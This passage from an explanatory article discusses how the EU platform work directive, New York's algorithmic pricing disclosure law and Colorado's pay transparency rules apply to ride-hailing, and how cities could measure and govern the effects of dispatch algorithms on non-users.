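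The delay matters because an EU directive normally can't be enforced directly against a private company. Until the other 23 countries act, drivers there can't take Uber to court for breaking the directive, though they can still rely on the GDPR and existing national law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that miss such deadlines, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for adopting whistleblower protections late.

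Formally adopting the directive may not improve workers' protection either. Unions have warned that some countries plan to use the occasion to weaken their existing labor laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026), although the directive says countries may not use it as a reason to reduce workers' protection. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

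### American laws on personalized prices and pay

State laws in the US have concentrated on disclosure. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires businesses that use an algorithm to set prices from a consumer's personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" beside those prices. The law exempts ride-hailing companies that use a passenger's location only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration.

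A rider who sees the notice learns that personal data affected the price, but not which data or whether the price went up or down. A rider who gets £4 off could see the same words as one who gets no discount. The notice is more useful to riders who can compare prices in another app than to those who have no other way to travel.

The New York law covers what consumers pay, so it doesn't require a similar notice when an algorithm uses a driver's data to set pay. The Colorado law lets drivers see how much of a fare the platform keeps, but not whether another driver would have been offered more for the same trip.

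### People with no account

None of these rights helps someone who neither drives for the platform nor rides with it. The directive protects people who work through platforms. The GDPR protects people whose data an organization holds, but Uber may hold no data about a resident kept awake by traffic or a taxi driver who has lost half of his customers, so they would have no records to request.

Giving them a say has to start with measuring the effects on them. A city can require platforms to report where and when cars drive without passengers, and compare this with traffic speeds and bus use. It could also survey taxi drivers' incomes. These figures alone would not show how much of the harm came from a particular algorithm. To test one, the city might ask a platform to alternate between two dispatch policies, as companies do in switchback experiments, and use the reported data to compare the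 empty miles under each.

Somebody also has to speak for the people affected. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms in public services, offers one model. It brought municipal staff together with ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, and civil society groups. The researchers chose the outside groups for their knowledge of how such systems affect citizens. The participants studied the city's public register of algorithms, then mapped the effects of one system together.

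This would be harder in ride-hailing, because a private company has no general duty to put its dispatch algorithm in a public register or send its engineers to a meeting. A city that licenses the company can require both as a condition of the license. An ombudsman or a residents' group could then examine how the algorithm works, and the city would have the power to act on what they found.

The representatives will often disagree. A taxi drivers' association has good reason to describe its members' losses, but it also gains from any limit on competitors, including one that leaves riders stranded. People on a congested street may want fewer cars, while people in a suburb without a bus may want more. An elected council has a better claim to decide between them than either group or the platform does. It can set limits that any algorithm must meet to operate in the city, such as a cap on empty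 miles in the center and a maximum wait in the suburbs.
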